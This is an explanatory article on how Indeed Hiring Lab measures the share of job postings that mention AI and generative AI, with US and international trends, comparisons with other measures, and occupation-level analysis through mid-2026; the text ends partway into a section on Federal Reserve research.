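# Indeed Hiring Lab's tracking of AI and generative AI mentions in job postings

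## How Hiring Lab counts AI mentions

Indeed Hiring Lab is the economic research arm of Indeed, a job-search website available in more than 60 markets and 28 languages. The Japanese company Recruit Holdings owns Indeed. Since September 2023, Hiring Lab has published the AI Tracker, which measures the percentage of job postings on Indeed that contain at least one keyword from its lists of AI and generative AI terms. Generative AI produces text, images or sound, as ChatGPT does. In the US, the percentage fell from 3.3% in March 2022 to 1.7% in August 2023, then rose to 5.9% by June 2026.

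An AI mention means only that a posting contains an AI keyword. An employer can write "artificial intelligence" without asking for any AI skill, and AI could change a job whose posting contains no such keyword. This makes "AI jobs" a misleading label for the counted postings, though people tend to use it and Hiring Lab did too at the launch.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2023) introduced the measure on 21 September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, when it was unclear whether generative AI would create jobs as well as change existing ones. In the first results, postings with generative AI terms had risen from almost none to 0.05% of the US total, while the broader AI share had roughly halved in a year and a half as tech hiring slumped. In its press release, Indeed (2023) described the tracker as a monthly look at the share of AI jobs by country and occupational sector.

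### From postings to a percentage

Hiring Lab looks for AI mentions in the stock of job postings visible on Indeed. According to its data FAQ, employers post some of these directly, and Indeed collects others from company career pages and applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to manage applications. Indeed excludes postings it judges to be low quality, and when it finds the same job in several places, it shows the job once. A posting is part of the stock on every day it stays up.

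Indeed Hiring Lab then searches job descriptions for keywords from two lists, one for AI and one for generative AI. In its January 2026 labor market update, it gave three examples from each: "Machine Learning", "Data Science" and "Artificial Intelligence" for AI, and "Generative AI", "Large Language Models" and "Chat GPT" for generative AI. (Large language models are the text-trained systems behind chatbots.) One keyword anywhere in the description is enough for a posting to count, and additional keywords don't make it count more.

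Hiring Lab then divides the number of postings with an AI mention by the number of all postings, and takes an average over the day in question and the six days before it:

AI Trackerₜ = 100 × (Aₜ/Nₜ + Aₜ₋₁/Nₜ₋₁ + … + Aₜ₋₆/Nₜ₋₆) ÷ 7

A is the number of postings that mention AI on a given day, and N is the total number of postings that day. It is unclear from the method notes whether Hiring Lab averages the daily percentages, as in this formula, or averages A and N first and then divides. The choice should hardly matter, because the stock of postings changes so little within a week.

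Suppose Indeed shows the same 100 postings every day for a week, and three of them contain a keyword. The first is for a data scientist and mentions "machine learning" eight times and "large language models" twice. The second is for an office manager at a firm whose standard blurb includes "we are an AI-first company", a line that Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) gives as an example of what such listings contain. The third is for a restaurant server and has a notice at the bottom that an artificial intelligence tool will sort the applications. Each posting counts once (assuming "AI" alone is on the keyword list, which seems very likely), so the AI Tracker stands at 3%, even though only the data scientist will work on AI.

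The keywords also capture some work that many people would not call AI. "Data Science" is on the list, so a posting for someone to run surveys and regressions can count without mentioning AI. In an article on job searches, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) described the Tracker as covering postings that mention AI "or an adjacent skill requirement". The Tracker also misses jobs that involve AI if the employer leaves it out of the posting, such as a copywriting job where the writer may use ChatGPT all day.

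### How the AI and GenAI series relate

The GenAI share is the percentage of postings with a term from the generative AI list. In August 2023 it was 0.05% in the US and the broader AI share was 1.7%, so about one AI posting in 34 had a generative AI term.

At launch, Hiring Lab plotted the AI and GenAI shares as separate lines. Its current notes define the headline figure as the share of "AI (and generative AI)" postings, so a posting counts if it contains a term from either list. The GenAI share is therefore part of the AI Tracker, and adding the two would count some postings twice.

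Subtracting the GenAI share from the AI Tracker doesn't isolate demand for older techniques such as machine learning. An employer who wants someone comfortable with chatbots may write only "artificial intelligence tools", and that posting counts toward the AI Tracker but not the GenAI share. The GenAI share therefore probably understates how many employers have generative AI in mind.

### The Job Postings Index

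Because the AI Tracker is a ratio, it can rise without any new AI postings. If employers withdraw 25 of the 97 other postings in the example above, the three AI postings make up 4% of the total instead of 3%.

Telling this apart from real growth requires the Job Postings Index, Hiring Lab's seasonally adjusted index of total postings, with 1 February 2020 set to 100. The US index stood at 101.0 on 30 June 2026, according to Hiring Lab's June update, so there were 1% more postings than just before the pandemic. Multiplying the AI share by the index shows how the number of AI postings has changed.

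Indeed Hiring Lab publishes its job postings index with and without seasonal adjustment. The unadjusted version is the better one to multiply by the AI Tracker's figures, because Hiring Lab's notes on the tracker contain nothing about seasonal adjustment. In November 2024, Hiring Lab adopted a new adjustment method for the index from the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, with seasonal factors projected from the preceding three years, and revised the index's whole history. Many people will find the index through FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, where *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) still describes the previous method, which relied on patterns from 2017 to 2019. Hiring Lab also interpolated the index for several missing dates in 2021 and 2022, around the first peak in AI mentions.

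### What is public, and whether old figures have changed

Indeed Hiring Lab keeps a public repository for the AI Tracker on GitHub. *AI job postings by country*, by the writer Dror Poleg, charts the series for several countries and describes it as daily data that Hiring Lab refreshes monthly. Researchers can also request a key to query the figures directly. The documentation for Indeed's *Hiring Lab API* lists the AI share as a daily, national series. Unlike the Job Postings Index, the AI share is not broken down by region or sector, so AI figures for single occupations have to come from Hiring Lab's articles.

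Indeed Hiring Lab also publishes the US number in monthly summaries. The May chartbook, *US Labor Market Trends* (2026), put it at 5.4% at the end of April, and the June update gives the 5.9% figure.

Hiring Lab's method notes give only the six example keywords, not the complete lists. Hiring Lab used a list of nearly 600 keywords to study the words around AI mentions. That number gives some idea of scale, but it is unclear whether the Tracker uses the same list.

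This gap matters because the vocabulary of AI changes quickly. If Hiring Lab adds terms as they come into use, some of the growth since 2023 could come from a longer list. If it doesn't, the Tracker misses postings that contain only the new terms. The three generative AI examples are the same in 2023 and 2026, but the rest of the list may have changed.

Published figures allow a partial check on whether Hiring Lab has changed its method. In September 2023 it gave the US share for March 2022 as 3.3%, and in the June 2026 update the 2022 peak is still 3.3%. The figure would probably have changed if Hiring Lab had made large changes to the older keywords or to its way of counting postings. But it could have added any number of new generative AI terms without affecting the old peak, because a term coined in 2024 cannot appear in a posting from March 2022. A better test would compare the values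 Hiring Lab published at different times for one date in 2024 or 2025. If they differ, the "What's new" tab of its data portal should explain why, since Hiring Lab said when it introduced the portal that it would announce changes of method and restatements there.

### Lightcast's count of AI skills

Lightcast, a labor market data company, produces the other widely used figure. Stanford University's yearly report on AI, the AI Index, uses this figure, and Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) takes it from there. Lightcast counts a job as an AI job if the posting text mentions at least one skill from a list that covers machine learning, natural language processing, generative AI, robotics, computer vision, and AI ethics and governance.

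This is closer to a count of jobs that require AI skill, though not as close as it looks. Our World in Data describes the rule in one place as a posting that "mentions" a skill and in another as a posting that "requests" one, but matching text against a list does not by itself distinguish a mention from a request.

Hiring Lab's percentages can't be expected to match Lightcast's, because the two companies use different lists of terms and different pools of job postings. Lightcast puts robotics in a separate category, while Hiring Lab's examples include data science. Lightcast collects postings from over 51,000 websites, according to Our World in Data, and Hiring Lab uses those displayed on Indeed.

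How a source treats time may matter just as much. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* treats the first appearance of an advertisement as the original and any copy within the next 60 days as a duplicate. An advertisement that an employer runs every day for a year therefore adds six to the count, while in a daily stock like Indeed's it is present on all 365 days. If AI postings stayed up for 60 days on average and other postings for 30, AI postings would make up about twice as large a share of Indeed's stock as of newly posted jobs, with no difference in what employers want. Yearly figures also lag behind daily ones when the share is rising, because the average for a year is lower than the December value.

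### The GenAI Skill Transformation Index

Hiring Lab has a second AI measure, AI exposure, which is easy to confuse with the Tracker because both are expressed as a percentage of Indeed postings. *AI at Work Report 2025* (Hering and Rojas, 2025) estimated how far generative AI could do or change the work of a job, whether or not the posting mentions AI.

They began with 2,884 skills that are common in US postings. Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, rated each skill from 1 to 5 on how well generative AI can solve problems with it and on how far it requires physical presence. Each model did this 15 times. Hering and Rojas took the most frequent of the 30 scores, and the lower one in a tie. The two scores together place a skill in one of four categories:

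| Category | What it means | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal transformation | People go on using the skill much as before | 40% |
| Assisted transformation | A person leads and AI helps | 19% |
| Hybrid transformation | AI does the routine bulk and a person oversees it | 40% |
| Full transformation | AI could do well-structured tasks alone | 1% |

Finally, Hiring Lab matched the skills to more than 53.5 million US postings from May 2024 to April 2025. Occupations with high exposure accounted for 26% of postings, several times the highest share that has contained an AI mention at any point.

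The two measures can easily give opposite results. In the typical nursing posting, 68% of the skills fall under minimal transformation, but the posting still adds one to the Tracker's count if the hospital promotes its AI in the company description. A software posting with none of the keywords isn't counted, even though 81% of the skills in a typical software posting fall under hybrid transformation.

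The exposure figures also depend on AI models' ratings of what AI can do, an odd kind of evidence, though human analysts reviewed the results. Both models date from the first half of 2025, and more capable ones have since been released. Hering and Rojas call the index a baseline, not an upper bound.

### Limits of postings as evidence

Indeed's postings are a large but imperfect sample of the job market. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) compared them with official statistics for eight countries, using data from 2018 to 2022. The totals moved closely together in most countries. The mix of sectors was similar, but in every country construction was over-represented and accommodation and food were under-represented. Most countries also had too many postings in professional services and too few in finance, manufacturing and healthcare. When Hiring Lab compared the occupations in postings with those of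 newly hired workers, the correlations were 0.72 to 0.86 in five European countries, 0.65 in Italy and 0.53 in Spain. It gave no such figure for the US.

Too few restaurant postings should raise the AI share, and too few finance postings should lower it. These distortions partly offset each other, but the net effect is unknown.

Rules and platform changes can also affect the numbers. Posting counts in New York state fell sharply in September 2023 with a new pay transparency law, and Indeed Hiring Lab deliberately left the drop in its index. If the missing postings mentioned AI more or less often than the rest, the AI share would have changed even if employers' needs had stayed the same.

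Job postings also don't correspond one-to-one with hires. Employers can use one posting to fill several openings, leave a posting up after they have filled the job, or hire without advertising. Indeed removes duplicate postings for job seekers' convenience, and Hiring Lab states in its FAQ that the removal is not meant to produce an accurate count of available jobs.

The largest gap is between what postings say about AI and how employers use it. Lightcast concedes in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* that some employers use AI buzzwords without clear meaning, others think AI skills are too ordinary to list, and others retrain existing staff without posting a job. Pawel Adrjan, who heads Hiring Lab's research for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, limited a separate study to job titles because, as Facilities Dive reported, the body of a posting can mention AI "in many different contexts".

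Fewer US employers mention AI in job postings than report using it. Indeed Hiring Lab applied the Tracker's keywords to US employers and found that 5.7% had at least one posting that mentioned AI in November 2025. At the end of that year, about 17% of businesses in the US Census Bureau's survey said they had used AI in some function in the previous two weeks.

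## The share of postings that mention AI, in the US and other countries

The US share of postings that mention AI passed its 2022 peak in 2025, but it is still well below the share in some other countries. Ireland's share is about 10%, and India and Singapore had passed that level by mid-2025. Much of the gap between countries comes from differences in the jobs employers advertise on Indeed.

### The US share since 2020

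Before the pandemic, roughly 1.9% of US postings mentioned AI (calculated below). The share began to climb in mid-2020 and peaked at 3.3% in March 2022. In its January 2026 update, Indeed Hiring Lab attributed this first rise to "traditional" AI, meaning machine learning and the modeling techniques common in data and computer science jobs.

Tech postings then fell sharply. By August 2023, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's launch article, postings in mathematics (a category that includes data science) were 56% below their early-2022 peak, and software postings were 65% below theirs. Total postings fell by only about a fifth, from around 160 on the Job Postings Index to a little over 125. The jobs most likely to mention AI became a smaller part of the total, and the share of postings mentioning AI fell to 1.7%.

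The share of software postings that mentioned AI also fell, from a peak of slightly more than 22% in early 2022 to 19% in June 2023, according to figures Indeed Hiring Lab published in March 2024. That is a drop of about a seventh, while the national share halved, so the drop in tech hiring probably explains most of the national decline.

The AI share in the AI Tracker was lowest in June 2023, at 1.64%, although people usually quote the August 2023 figure of 1.7% as the low point. The share kept falling for about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because generative AI postings were still far too rare to offset the loss of data science and software postings.

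The recovery was slow at first, and the share had only reached 2% by the end of February 2024. Indeed Hiring Lab found that mathematics postings fell another 3.5% and software postings another 11% between June 2023 and February 2024, so a rebound in tech hiring doesn't explain the recovery. The largest contribution came from software employers, who mentioned AI in 22% of their postings, up from 19%. These figures imply that the number of software postings mentioning AI rose by only about 3%, so the share in software increased mostly because other postings declined.

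The share was still under 3% in mid-2025, according to Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines*, and reached 4.2% in December 2025. It then rose by nearly 0.3 percentage points a month in the first half of 2026, to 5.9% in June, compared with an average rise of less than 0.1 points a month from its low in June 2023 to the end of 2025.

Indeed Hiring Lab published the 5.9% figure for June 2026 in a summary on 23 July. Poleg's chart of the daily series continues to 31 July and shows the share rising in every country selected.

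### The GenAI share

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, 0.003% of US job postings contained a generative AI term. The share had reached 0.05% by the end of August, five times its level four months earlier. Indeed Hiring Lab found a share of 0.11% at the end of February 2024, more than 30 times the January 2023 figure.

Percentage growth then slowed, as it was bound to from such a low base. Indeed Hiring Lab put the share at 0.1% in January 2024 and 0.3% in January 2025, a 170% rise based on unrounded figures. Its US summaries for February to June 2026 give only the broader AI share, so they don't show how much of this year's acceleration involves postings that explicitly mention generative AI.

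The AI share rose by 0.36 percentage points between June 2023 and February 2024, but the GenAI share was 0.11% at the end of that period. Generative AI postings therefore account for less than a third of this recovery, even if none of them contained an older keyword such as "machine learning".

This doesn't fit well with Indeed Hiring Lab's January 2026 update, which says that demand for generative AI skills began to push the share back up in mid-2023. That explanation could still be right if many employers wanted those skills but used only general AI terms in their postings. There is no way to confirm this from the two series.

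### Share and number of AI postings

At the end of 2025, the share of US postings that mention AI reached a record, even though the number of those postings was below its own record. Total US postings had fallen by about a third since early 2022.

Two calculations make the difference clear. Neither is Hiring Lab's own, though both use its published figures.

The first gives the AI share before the pandemic. At the end of 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the number of AI postings was 134% above its level in February 2020, and the number of all postings was 6% above. The share had therefore grown by a factor of

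2.34 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 2.2

Dividing the December share of 4.2% by 2.2 gives a share of about 1.9% for February 2020. The low of 1.64% in June 2023 was below that pre-pandemic level, so the tech slump had erased all of the earlier rise.

The second calculation multiplies the AI share by the Job Postings Index to compare the number of AI postings with its level at the 2022 peak. In March 2022 the share was 3.3% and the index was near 160. For December 2025 and June 2026, the ratios to that peak are

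(4.2 × 106) ÷ (3.3 × 160) ≈ 0.84

(5.9 × 101) ÷ (3.3 × 160) ≈ 1.13

There were about 16% fewer AI postings in December 2025 than at the 2022 peak, even though the share of postings that mentioned AI was more than a quarter higher. By June 2026 there were about 13% more than at the peak.

The same method works for the other dates with a published share:

| Date | AI share | Job Postings Index | Number of AI postings (March 2022 = 100, own calculation) |
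|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | about 1.9% (calculated) | 100 | 36 |
| March 2022 | 3.3% | about 160 | 100 |
| August 2023 | 1.7% | just over 125 | 40 |
| February 2024 | 2.0% | 118 | 45 |
| December 2025 | 4.2% | 106 | 84 |
| February 2026 | 4.9% | 102 | 95 |
| April 2026 | 5.4% | 102.4 | 105 |
| May 2026 | 5.7% | 100.4 | 108 |
| June 2026 | 5.9% | 101 | 113 |

The shares for 2026 come from the Indeed Hiring Lab chartbooks for March and May and the monthly snapshots for May and June. By these figures, the number of AI postings passed its 2022 peak in about March or April 2026, several months after the share did. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of AI postings fell by about 60%, while the share fell by half.

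The last column is approximate, and its least certain input is the index at the peak, which Indeed Hiring Lab describes only as "roughly 160". That value fits a report by the financial information company S&P Global, which put Indeed postings close to 37% below their 2022 height. With 155 instead of 160, December 2025 is 13% below the peak and June 2026 is 17% above it. With 165, the figures are 18% below and 9% above.

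The table also uses the seasonally adjusted index, which could distort a comparison of December with March. The index values for August 2023 and February 2024 predate the November 2024 revision.

Two statements from Indeed Hiring Lab support these results. It reported that the number of AI postings "almost tripled" between February 2020 and March 2022, and the table implies a factor of 2.8. It also reported that AI postings at the end of 2025 were still below their early-2022 peak. Neither statement confirms the finding that they have since passed that peak, but only a fairly large error would reverse it.

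A fall in total postings explains little of the growth in the AI share in 2026. The accounting firm KPMG noted on 1 September that Indeed's postings had been flat for almost a year (*Labor market holds steady*, 2026). Between December and June, the AI share rose by 40% and the number of AI postings by about 34%, so nearly all of the increase came from additional postings that mention AI. Some of these may be for jobs that employers would have advertised anyway, but without mentioning AI.

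### Other countries

The tech slowdown reduced AI shares outside the US as well. When Indeed Hiring Lab compared eight countries in August 2023, the US was in the lower half. Later figures are patchier:

| Country | August 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | – | 10.1% (June) | 14.8% (June) | – |
| India | – | 8.2% (September) | 11.7% (September) | – |
| Ireland | 2.9% | 4.3% (March) | 6.4% (March) | about 10% (January) |
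| Spain | 3.8% | – | – | – |
| Australia | 2.2% | – | – | – |
| Canada | 1.9% | – | – | – |
| US | 1.7% | 2.0% (February) | 4.2% (December) | 5.9% (June) |
| Germany | 1.6% | – | – | – |
| UK | 1.6% | – | – | – |
| France | 1.2% | – | – | – |

Ireland was the only country Indeed Hiring Lab named as having an increase in the three months before August 2023, and its share has more than tripled since. The figures for March 2024 and March 2025 come from *Share of GenAI jobs triples since 2024* (2025), by the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ. By January 2026, one in ten Irish postings mentioned AI, a higher share than in the US, the UK, France or Germany, according to RTÉ's *One in ten job postings now reference AI* (2026).

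The Indian figures are from Indeed Hiring Lab's *September 2025 IN Labour Market Update* (2025), which ranked India second to Singapore among Indeed's markets. According to Human Resources Director's *Singapore's job postings rebound in June*, postings in Singapore that mention AI "went up by 14.8%, an increase of 10.1% from a year ago". This makes little sense as written, but it almost certainly means that 14.8% of postings mentioned AI, up from 10.1% a year earlier. A share of that size would also fit with Singapore ranking ahead of India three months later.

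In India and Singapore, the share grew faster than the number of AI postings, as it did in the US before 2026. India's share rose by 43% in the year to September 2025, but its total postings fell by 16.2%, so the number of AI postings grew by about 20%. Singapore's share rose by 47%, and the same calculation gives a rise of roughly 28% in its AI postings.

The share of postings that mention generative AI (GenAI) was tiny at first but grew quickly everywhere. In the US it grew 3.5 times between September 2023 and September 2024, and Indeed Hiring Lab found even faster growth in other countries. Euronews (2025) reported, using Indeed's data, that the share more than doubled in major European economies in the year to March 2025. Ireland had the highest share in the 2023 comparison, at 0.13%. In 2025 its share reached 0.7%, according to RTÉ, while the US, the UK, Germany, France, Australia and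 Canada were all at or below 0.3%. Singapore's share was much higher, at 1.7% in June 2025.

SEEK, a job site, competes with Indeed in New Zealand and Australia. Tilo (2026), in *More New Zealand job ads mentioning AI as demand rises*, reported that 3.7% of SEEK's New Zealand ads referred to AI skills in July 2026, compared with 2.1% in Australia. These figures don't belong in the table above because SEEK has a different pool of ads and identifies AI skills differently. Comparing SEEK's 2.1% with Indeed's 2.2% for Australia in August 2023 would suggest that Australian employers' interest in AI had not grown in three years, which is hard to believe when SEEK's New Zealand count nearly doubled in the past year.

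### Obstacles to comparing countries

The mix of jobs on Indeed differs between countries, and this alone can produce large gaps in the share of postings that mention AI. Suppose employers in each of two countries mention AI in 25% of tech postings and 2% of all others. If tech makes up 10% of postings in the first country and 40% in the second, the share of all postings that mention AI is 4.3% in the first and 11.2% in the second.

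In data and analytics, the field where postings mention AI most often, 39% of Indian postings did so in September 2025, compared with 45% of US postings in December, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Yet India's overall share was nearly three times as high as that of the US. Indeed Hiring Lab cautions that its Indian postings skew towards tech, management and sales, and leave out the informal work common in India.

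Tech also accounts for much of Ireland's share, as RTÉ points out. The tech sector is a large part of the Irish economy, so a high AI share reflects the country's job market as well as who advertises on Indeed. Irish employers outside tech also mention AI, for example in arts and entertainment, human resources and sales.

Comparing one occupation across countries removes part of the problem and can change the ranking. In September 2024, 5.1% of US data analytics postings contained a generative AI term. Indeed Hiring Lab found higher percentages in Australia, Canada, Ireland, Singapore and Spain, and lower percentages in the UK, Germany and France. Australia and Canada don't stand out in the national generative AI figures from spring 2025.

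In the same analysis, four occupational categories in the US had no generative AI mentions, compared with 10 in the UK, 13 in Canada and 22 in Australia. Indeed Hiring Lab read this as a sign that generative AI was more widely used across sectors in the US. The difference could partly be because the other countries have fewer postings. If one posting in 2,000 contains a term, a category with 20,000 postings will almost certainly include some mentions, while a category with 500 probably won't.

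The effect of language is harder to assess because the example keywords in Hiring Lab's notes are all English, with no German, French or Spanish equivalents. A search for English terms alone would miss "künstliche Intelligenz" in a German posting, though it would catch "machine learning", which German employers often leave in English. Translating the list is also difficult, since "ai" is an ordinary word in French (as in "j'ai", "I have") and Italian ("to the").

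Missed AI terms in French and German postings might help explain the low shares for France and Germany in 2023. But the UK, where postings are in English, had the same share as Germany, and Spain had the highest share of all. Spain's lead may have more to do with which jobs are advertised, since the occupations advertised there don't closely match actual hires.

Comparing growth between countries is usually safer than comparing levels, because each country's mix of jobs and the language of its postings change slowly. Canada may be an exception. It led the countries in Poleg's chart in July 2026, and Wilson (2026) reported in *Ontario* that the province's share had tripled. One possible cause is a new Ontario law requiring employers to disclose in their postings when they use AI to screen applicants.

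## Which occupations and employers account for the growth

News reports often confuse the percentage of an occupation's postings that mention AI with the percentage of all AI postings that come from that occupation. Even if half of a small occupation's postings mention AI, they can still make up very little of the national total of AI postings.

The size of the occupation connects the two:

occupation's share of AI postings = share within the occupation × occupation's share of all postings ÷ national AI share

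In January 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab found that a quarter of US management consultant postings mentioned generative AI. Consultants also made up 12.4% of all postings that mentioned it, up from 0.2% a year earlier. Since 0.3% of all US postings mentioned generative AI, these figures imply that consultants had only about 0.15% of all postings, or one in every 700.

Occupations also rank differently on the two measures. Of the postings for machine learning engineers, 29% mentioned GenAI, a higher share than for consultants, but machine learning engineers accounted for fewer of the GenAI postings. Among postings for data scientists, 18% mentioned GenAI.

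Indeed Hiring Lab traced the jump in consulting to a few large employers. Based on the published figures, the GenAI share rose 170% that year and would have risen about 137% without consultants, who account for about a fifth of the increase.

The occupation figures in Indeed Hiring Lab's 2023 launch article, 19% for mathematics and 12% for software development, are ambiguous. According to the text, almost one in five AI postings were in mathematics, so 19% is the occupation's share of all AI postings. But the chart's title, "Mathematics has highest AI jobs share", could equally mean that 19% of mathematics postings were AI postings.

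For software, the wording in the text is probably right, because Hiring Lab later put the share of software postings that mention AI at 19% for June 2023, not 12%. But the article gives industrial engineering 5%, which seems high for such a specialized field if it means 5% of all AI postings. The later 19% figure is the better baseline for measuring how much more often software postings mention AI now.

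### Shares within occupations

Indeed Hiring Lab published a ranking for December 2025, and its April 2026 snapshot has a newer figure for software:

| Occupation | Start of 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and analytics | – | 45% | – |
| Software development | – | 20% or more | over 47% |
| IT systems and solutions | – | 20% or more | – |
| Scientific research and development | – | 20% or more | – |
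| Marketing | 8.4% | 14.9% | – |
| Human resources | 4.4% | 8.8% | – |
| Accounting | – | 6% | – |

Data and analytics had the highest share of postings mentioning AI in December, so software's share was below 45% then. Software passed that level within four months, but more than half of its postings in April didn't mention AI.

AI is also appearing in more job titles. Indeed Hiring Lab counts a standardized job title as AI-touched if at least five postings in a quarter mention AI in the title the employer wrote. The US had 264 such titles in early 2022, 159 in early 2023 and 822 in early 2026, when they made up 8.3% of all titles. Of the 822, 63% were outside tech. Most AI-touched titles were also outside tech in Germany, the Netherlands, France and the UK, but not in Spain.

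This is a measure of breadth, not volume. With a threshold of five, 822 titles could represent as few as 4,110 postings.

### Tech and everything else

Tech postings that mention AI and tech postings overall have moved in opposite directions since early 2024. Compared with February 2020, Indeed had roughly 45% more tech postings with an AI mention when 2025 ended, but 34% fewer tech postings overall, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The share of tech postings that mentioned AI had therefore grown by a factor of about 2.2 (1.45 ÷ 0.66) since February 2020.

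Yet tech's share of AI postings fell. AI postings across all occupations were up 134% over the same period, compared with 45% in tech, so tech's share was about 38% smaller than in February 2020 (1.45 / 2.34 ≈ 0.62).

At least two-thirds of the net growth in AI postings since the pandemic began must have come from occupations outside tech. Even if every AI posting in February 2020 had been in tech, a 45% rise in those postings would account for only a third of the 134% rise overall (45 ÷ 134). Tech's share of the recovery since 2023 could be larger, because that count starts after the tech slump.

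Indeed Hiring Lab found the same split between AI postings and all postings in human resources, banking and finance, management, marketing, project management and accounting. Postings in these fields mention AI less often than tech postings do, but the fields together have many more postings.

### A small number of employers

AI postings come from very few companies. In 2025 Indeed reported that 1% of companies accounted for 90% of AI postings and that 95% had none. On average, a company in the top 1% had 36 times as many AI postings as a company in the 4% that accounted for the rest.

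Some of this concentration would appear with any keyword, since a hospital chain or a national retailer advertises far more jobs than a local firm. Indeed gave no comparable figure for all postings, so it is unclear how unusual the concentration is for AI. It still makes the AI Tracker sensitive to decisions at a few companies. If one very large employer adds a sentence about AI to its standard company description, thousands of its postings can start counting as AI mentions at once.

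The pattern is consistent with Indeed Hiring Lab's *Global Labor Market and Workforce Trends* (2026), which describes fast AI adoption in large tech and professional services firms and much slower adoption elsewhere.

### The software rebound

Software is the main test case for whether AI is adding jobs, because total software postings have started to grow again. In a study published on 8 July 2026, Guillermo Gallacher of Indeed Hiring Lab compared US postings with their level on 24 February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Software postings had risen by almost 15% since then, while postings overall had fallen by 7%.

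The rebound started from a low level. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. They were also roughly two-thirds below their early-2022 peak, if Hiring Lab's 2023 figures for that peak are still accurate.

Gallacher then compared occupations by how far AI could change their work (AI exposure). The most exposed occupations generally lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but generally gained the most between May 2025 and May 2026. Gallacher acknowledges that both comparisons are simple correlations that don't control for other causes.

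Gallacher found that senior roles made up 71% of the net increase in software jobs between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, and some jobs were in both groups. On its website, Indeed Hiring Lab summarizes this as senior, AI-fluent roles "driving nearly all of the recent gains".

The published numbers don't establish that. Jobs that are both senior and AI-titled account for between 8% (71 + 37 − 100) and 37% of the increase, assuming the number of jobs that are neither didn't fall. The summary could still be right if "AI-fluent" includes jobs that mention AI only in the description, but Gallacher gives no figure for those.

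The 71% also looks less striking because most software postings are senior anyway. A separate Indeed Hiring Lab study put the senior share at 69.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose there were 100 software postings in May 2025 and 114 a year later, in line with the 14% annual growth Hiring Lab reported for April. About 10 of the 14 extra postings would be senior. If 69.3% of the 114 were senior, senior postings rose from 69 to 79, or about 14%, while the others rose by about 13%.

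So senior roles dominate the rebound mostly because they dominate software postings. This calculation assumes that both studies define seniority the same way, which Gallacher's article doesn't confirm. The seniority study used an algorithm that sorts postings by responsibilities and required training. Senior roles typically require at least five years of experience, and entry-level roles no more than one.

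The shift toward senior roles is clearer over a longer period and in the labor market as a whole. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the senior share of tech postings grew by 9 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, and most of that gain came from a decline in the mid-level share. Across all occupations, senior postings rose 14.7% in the year to May 2026, while entry-level postings fell 7.5%. Senior jobs are only about 14% of US postings, so even a large rise in them adds little to total postings.

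Jobs with AI in the title accounted for about 37% of the increase in software postings. They almost certainly made up a much smaller share of all software postings when the rebound began, so they must have grown faster than other software jobs. The remaining 63% or so of the increase came from jobs without AI in the title, and was enough on its own to raise software postings by about 9%.

Software postings have also recovered in the UK, where Fortune (2026) reported a 14% rise, much of it in senior roles and jobs directly linked to AI. Gallacher found that software's share of all postings was rising in most of the large economies studied, but not in Germany or France. Claude Code's launch alone can't explain that difference. Gallacher suggests companies in English-speaking countries may have adopted such tools earlier.

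### Is AI adding jobs?

Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist, told a Fortune conference in May that AI was "creating a whole bunch of new jobs" and that demand was growing most in the sectors most exposed to it (Burleigh, 2026, *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing*). Indeed Hiring Lab made the claim more cautiously in its June snapshot, writing that AI exposure, once associated with lost jobs, now seems to be associated with new ones.

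Growth in AI postings doesn't by itself show that employers are adding jobs, because they can mention AI in postings for jobs they would have advertised anyway. The share of software postings that mention AI rose from 22% in February 2024 to 47% in April 2026. If there were 1,000 software postings in each of those months, the number mentioning AI would have risen from 220 to 470 with no increase in total postings.

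There is good evidence that some AI postings are reworded versions of old ones. In the job-title study, Indeed Hiring Lab found that many jobs with AI in the title have existed for decades. Its examples include "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" and "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included". Nobody has published an estimate of how many AI postings have been reworded in this way.

The rise in total software postings is better evidence for Gudell's view, because rewording a posting doesn't change the total. Employers are advertising more software jobs than a year ago, but it is hard to attribute the increase to AI.

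The recovery in exposed occupations may be partly a rebound, because they had fallen furthest and large declines often partly reverse. According to *Looking for the Ladder*, from the US economic policy organization EIG, the earlier drop in hiring for these occupations coincided with the Federal Reserve's rate increases from 2022. If higher rates caused much of that drop, the end of the increases could also have caused some of the recovery.

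Gudell's statement about the most exposed sectors is also too broad. Indeed Hiring Lab reported that marketing and data analysis postings, like software postings, were still roughly 30% or more below their February 2020 levels. Fortune reported double-digit falls in accounting and marketing in the UK, two office occupations that AI could change considerably. Gallacher's correlation is an average across occupations, and most of the largest occupations on Indeed have low or moderate exposure. Total US postings fell 3.7% in the year to June 2026, even as exposed occupations recovered.

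In its snapshot for April 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that the layoff rate in the information sector had doubled in a year to 2.4%, and attributed part of the increase to AI. AI can also create jobs that the Tracker doesn't capture. The June snapshot describes surging demand for workers to build and maintain data centers, but a posting for an electrician at one of these sites may not mention AI.

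Economists outside Indeed also disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) cites The Economist's estimate that AI has created 1 million US jobs. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) raise the possibility that AI is slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

### What the Federal Reserve banks found

Two regional Federal Reserve banks have looked for AI's effect in Lightcast's job postings using Anthropic's measure of occupations' exposure to AI, rather than counts of AI mentions. The measure is based on use of Anthropic's Claude models, and an occupation scores higher if people use Claude to automate more of its tasks. It covers all postings in an occupation, whether or not they mention AI.

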